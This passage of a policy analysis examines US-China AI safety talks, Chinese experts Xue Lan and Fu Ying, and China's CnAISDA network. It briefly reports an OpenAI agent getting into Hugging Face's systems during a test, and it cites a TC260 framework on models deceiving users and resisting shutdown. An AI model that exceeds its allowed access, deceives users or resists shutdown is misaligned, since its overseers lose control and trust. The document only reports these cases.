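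The sequence is weak evidence that Chinese experts persuaded Beijing, because Washington made the proposal, and a persuaded Beijing would more naturally have raised the idea itself. Chinese experts may have made their own officials readier to accept it, or American participants in the dialogue may have passed the idea to Washington, but nobody has said publicly that either happened.

The talks were also held through trade channels rather than the foreign ministry, where Fu used to work. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson described them as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent's counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng.

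Events that summer had given both governments a reason to want an alert system. Xiao gave the example of an OpenAI agent that, during a test, got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diplomats could also use the nuclear hotlines of the Cold War as an obvious model.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Bessent's plan resembles what Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked of the UN Security Council. But Amodei spoke on 23 September, three days after Bessent made the proposal, so that speech can't have prompted it.

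Xiao wrote that IDAIS and other expert meetings were already discussing many of the technical issues, but that the main obstacles were political. Like Xiao, Cui Tiankai had ties to the government and asked for official talks. Cui, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing on 15 September that AI was an area where "we should go ahead and build up" dialogue, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

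After the September agreement, Xue needed no inside knowledge to make his October forecast about sharing information on frontier risks, because the governments had announced the incident channel 12 days earlier.

After the experts' three joint reports on terminology, the two governments still used different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

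Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said the new dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the spring, Xiao had suggested joint discussions of testing. IDAIS signatories had been asking for tests since at least 2025, but they wanted governments to require them, while Bessent promised only to share methods.

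After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the June CISS report, Sun had proposed extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons and suggested that experts first work out the details in unofficial talks. Within five months, by Bessent's account, the presidents had gone further than Sun asked. The agreement is a good match for Sun's proposal in substance, but officials could also have thought of extending an existing promise without help.

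At Shenzhen, Trump still rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). None of the steps the two governments have announced comes close to the bans that Xue and Fu signed in 2024.

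## What researchers have found about their influence and independence

Xue and Fu's influence has been clearer inside China than in the official talks with Washington. They helped bring about CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study the risks of advanced AI and sometimes test for them. The fullest account of how this happened is by Singer and colleagues, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in June 2025. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents.

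Interviews can reveal arguments that nobody wrote down, but people who helped build an organisation tend to remember their own role as important. The officials who approved CnAISDA are also probably the least willing to explain their reasons to foreign researchers. The study is therefore more reliable on what the experts were trying to do than on why the government approved it.

### How CnAISDA came about

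Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit. In June 2024 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, spoke on a panel at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference. Several Chinese panellists responded by welcoming the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later the Party leadership adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", without saying which risks it meant.

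Months of rumour followed. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up rival institutions, and websites appeared under the name of China's institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the UN with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The network debuted publicly on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. It linked existing universities and laboratories with two research bodies under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose one group over the others.

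Xue is one of CnAISDA's leaders, his institute co-hosted the launch, and the network's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Fu's name was not on CnAISDA's website, but she announced the network at a side event in Paris and in a newspaper article, where she wrote that it was "established with government support".

Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government Fu meant, but they suggested the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful state planning agency. The same three researchers reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed the government's backing by October 2025. So Fu had described the state's position accurately before any official is known to have confirmed it. This is a reason to take her seriously when she reports facts about Chinese policy.

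The exact relationship was still unclear in October. CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and over 100 employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

### Sincere experts and practical officials

Singer and colleagues concluded that the experts' fear of catastrophe is genuine, mostly on the basis of their past warnings. Yao, a co-founder of IDAIS, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". That year Xue co-wrote a *Science* article about the possibility of irreversibly losing control of AI. The evidence that Xue's fear is genuine has since become stronger. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers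 to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng told the Capitol Hill panel that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence, and Xue did not correct him. The Chinese government has not called for such a stop.

There is less evidence of what Fu personally thinks. Her signatures on IDAIS statements suggest that she takes extreme risks seriously, but she has spent most of her career presenting Chinese policy to foreigners, and CnAISDA gave her another chance to do so. Neither she nor Xue has visibly suffered for these views, so the best available evidence that they are sincere is that they have kept expressing them.

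The researchers' other conclusion, that the government probably backed the experts mainly to take part in international discussions, is better supported because it doesn't depend on anyone's account of their own feelings. The government launched CnAISDA in Paris, with a website that most Chinese officials would have no reason to read. If it had been chiefly worried about dangerous Chinese models, it would presumably have given the new body some power to test them. Other countries' institutes had already formed a network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted CnAISDA at the time as a way for China to join the international discussions. CnAISDA's loose structure doesn't in itself show that the government was half-hearted, because Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

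### Did the experts influence the Politburo?

Singer and colleagues went further, suggesting that the group may be influencing China's leaders. Part of their evidence is a study session on AI held on 25 April 2025 by the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people. Xi told the session that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In Paris two months earlier, CnAISDA had called for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

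Singer argued in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions to the session, that Xi's words showed CnAISDA "gaining meaningful influence". An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk also thought they echoed the launch document. But two other forum contributors, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and in a national emergency plan that China revised in February 2025. China's UN ambassador had also called for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in July 2023, in the "stop button" speech that MIRI quotes.

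| Xi's wording in April 2025 | In CnAISDA's launch document? | In an earlier official text? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of risks | Yes | Yes, the ambassador's 2023 speech |
| Emergency response | No | Yes, in similar words, in the same speech |
| AI that is safe, reliable and controllable | Yes | Yes, the Politburo's 2018 session on AI |
| "Unprecedented" risks | No | No, this was a first for the leadership |

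Every point on this list that Xi and CnAISDA have in common had already appeared in official language. The one new word, "unprecedented", isn't in the launch document. The resemblance is also weaker in Chinese, where CnAISDA asked only for "early warning" (预警) about dangerous systems and did not mention thresholds.

Singer's other example was the phrase "global public good", which he thought Xi had borrowed from statements such as the one IDAIS issued in Venice. Xue had led the drafting of a report that applied the phrase to AI safety. The ChinaTalk contributor points out that Xi said "international public good" (国际公共产品), which Xinhua mistranslated in its English report, and that he was talking about sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries. Someone may have adapted Xue's idea for a different purpose, but we can't tell from the wording alone.

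The 2021 norms came from Xue's committee, so if Xi's drafters used them, he may still have influenced the leadership through an advisory post years before CnAISDA existed. He has also lectured at Politburo study sessions three times, most recently in 2019 on emergency management, a field in which "early warning" and "emergency response" are common terms. These lectures are better evidence of access than any shared phrase. Whether a lecturer can change anyone's mind is less clear, because Party staff work on the text with the speaker for months and may hold as many as three rehearsals.

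Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist, gave the lecture at the April 2025 session. His university, Xi'an Jiaotong, is not one of CnAISDA's founding institutions. Helen Toner of Georgetown University wrote in the DigiChina forum that she was struck mostly by how closely the session matched earlier Party messages on AI. Xinhua's report did not mention language models or superintelligence.

Comparing documents can show that a phrase was already in use before someone supposedly introduced it, but not who read what. Much stronger evidence of influence would be an unusual proposal that Xue or Fu made first, before any ministry, and that later appeared in a binding rule, but Singer and colleagues did not find one.

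### What CnAISDA does now

Singer and colleagues had expected the World AI Conference in July 2025 to be an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The result was modest. Chinese companies renewed a set of voluntary safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was missing from the second. Xue later told the Capitol Hill panel that "we organized" the companies, which suggests that he regards this as his group's work. By October the researchers had concluded that CnAISDA had taken "little substantive action" on risks that could affect the whole world.

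A year later, CnAISDA still served mainly as a way to meet foreigners. At a closed evening session in Shanghai in July 2026, Yao and Xue spoke to more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies. One topic was the role AI safety institutions should have, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). I-AIIG also described CnAISDA as "representing China" in its exchanges with foreign institutes. A foreigner who meets Xue as a leader of CnAISDA is therefore meeting someone closer to a delegate than to a private scholar.

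CnAISDA's members do the technical work under their own names. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a member institute under the industry ministry, invited companies to register for a new round of safety evaluations in 2026. Shanghai AI Laboratory, another member, may be the country's most capable tester of frontier models. Paul Triolo, who attended the 2026 conference, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because Beijing prefers to spread such work across many organisations. But in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he writes that he found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release. There is no public sign that CnAISDA has that power either.

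### Two ways of quoting Chinese experts

MIRI and Concordia AI both quote Chinese experts to foreign readers, but they present the quotations differently. MIRI's memo, updated in October 2026, lists statements by leaders and scholars together as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. The list includes both Xi's warning about loss of control and Xue's complaint to Sanders about "fragmented" international efforts.

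Concordia's newsletter summarised what several experts, including two from Fu's centre, had published around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Concordia wrote that these views "do not reflect official government policy" but "help shape the domestic debate" (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

Concordia's approach is safer because a reader of MIRI's memo could easily count its 13 entries as 13 separate signals from China. Eight of them concern leaders, state bodies or declarations that China joined, and these would support MIRI's argument on their own. The other five concern CnAISDA, Zeng, Xue and Fu's deputy Xiao Qian, who belong to one small, closely connected group. Concordia's warning has weaknesses too, since the newsletter gives no example of an expert changing the domestic debate, and Concordia works with some of the institutions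 in CnAISDA.

### The sceptics and the reply to them

American critics of the Capitol Hill panel focused on who Xue works for. Before the event, Fox News pointed to his committee's link with the science ministry, and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said worries about AI were legitimate but Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them. Treasury Secretary Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

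Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together too (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). Less than five months later, Bessent himself proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials. In any case, Xue's employer is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false.

Alex Colville made a better argument in a 2025 article for China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language. Colville argued that Chinese regulators put political control first when they talk about "AI safety". Standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025 required developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity", headed the list. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the original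 safety commitments contributed to these standards. No company can legally launch a model in China without passing the regulator's review.

Colville does not mention Xue or Fu, but the argument gives reason to doubt that their warnings are a good guide to policy. They can be sincere about loss of control while the officials with power over Chinese companies mostly care about something else. Alvin Graylin came back from Shanghai in July 2026 with a similar impression. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and he thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress.

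Triolo attended the same conference and thought the official meaning of safety was starting to widen. One leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Two months later, a framework from the standards body TC260 described the risk of models deceiving their users and resisting being shut down, so Colville's description of official priorities is less complete than it was in 2025. Making companies test for these risks is still much harder than listing them in a framework.

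Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher whom Colville criticises by name, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that talks do not need trust, so his case holds even if the sceptics are right about Beijing. Americans can't take a Chinese official's word that China is testing for some danger, but a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about it. Sheehan was writing mainly about official talks, though he recommends unofficial ones for less sensitive subjects. The same reasoning is a good argument for meeting Xue and Fu, who can explain how Chinese specialists understand a risk even if they can't promise that anyone will act on it.

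Sheehan writes that "we should walk away" if Chinese officials are only interested in offering safety measures in return for looser American controls on chip exports. His worry has a basis in the first official talks in 2024, where the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese side brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).
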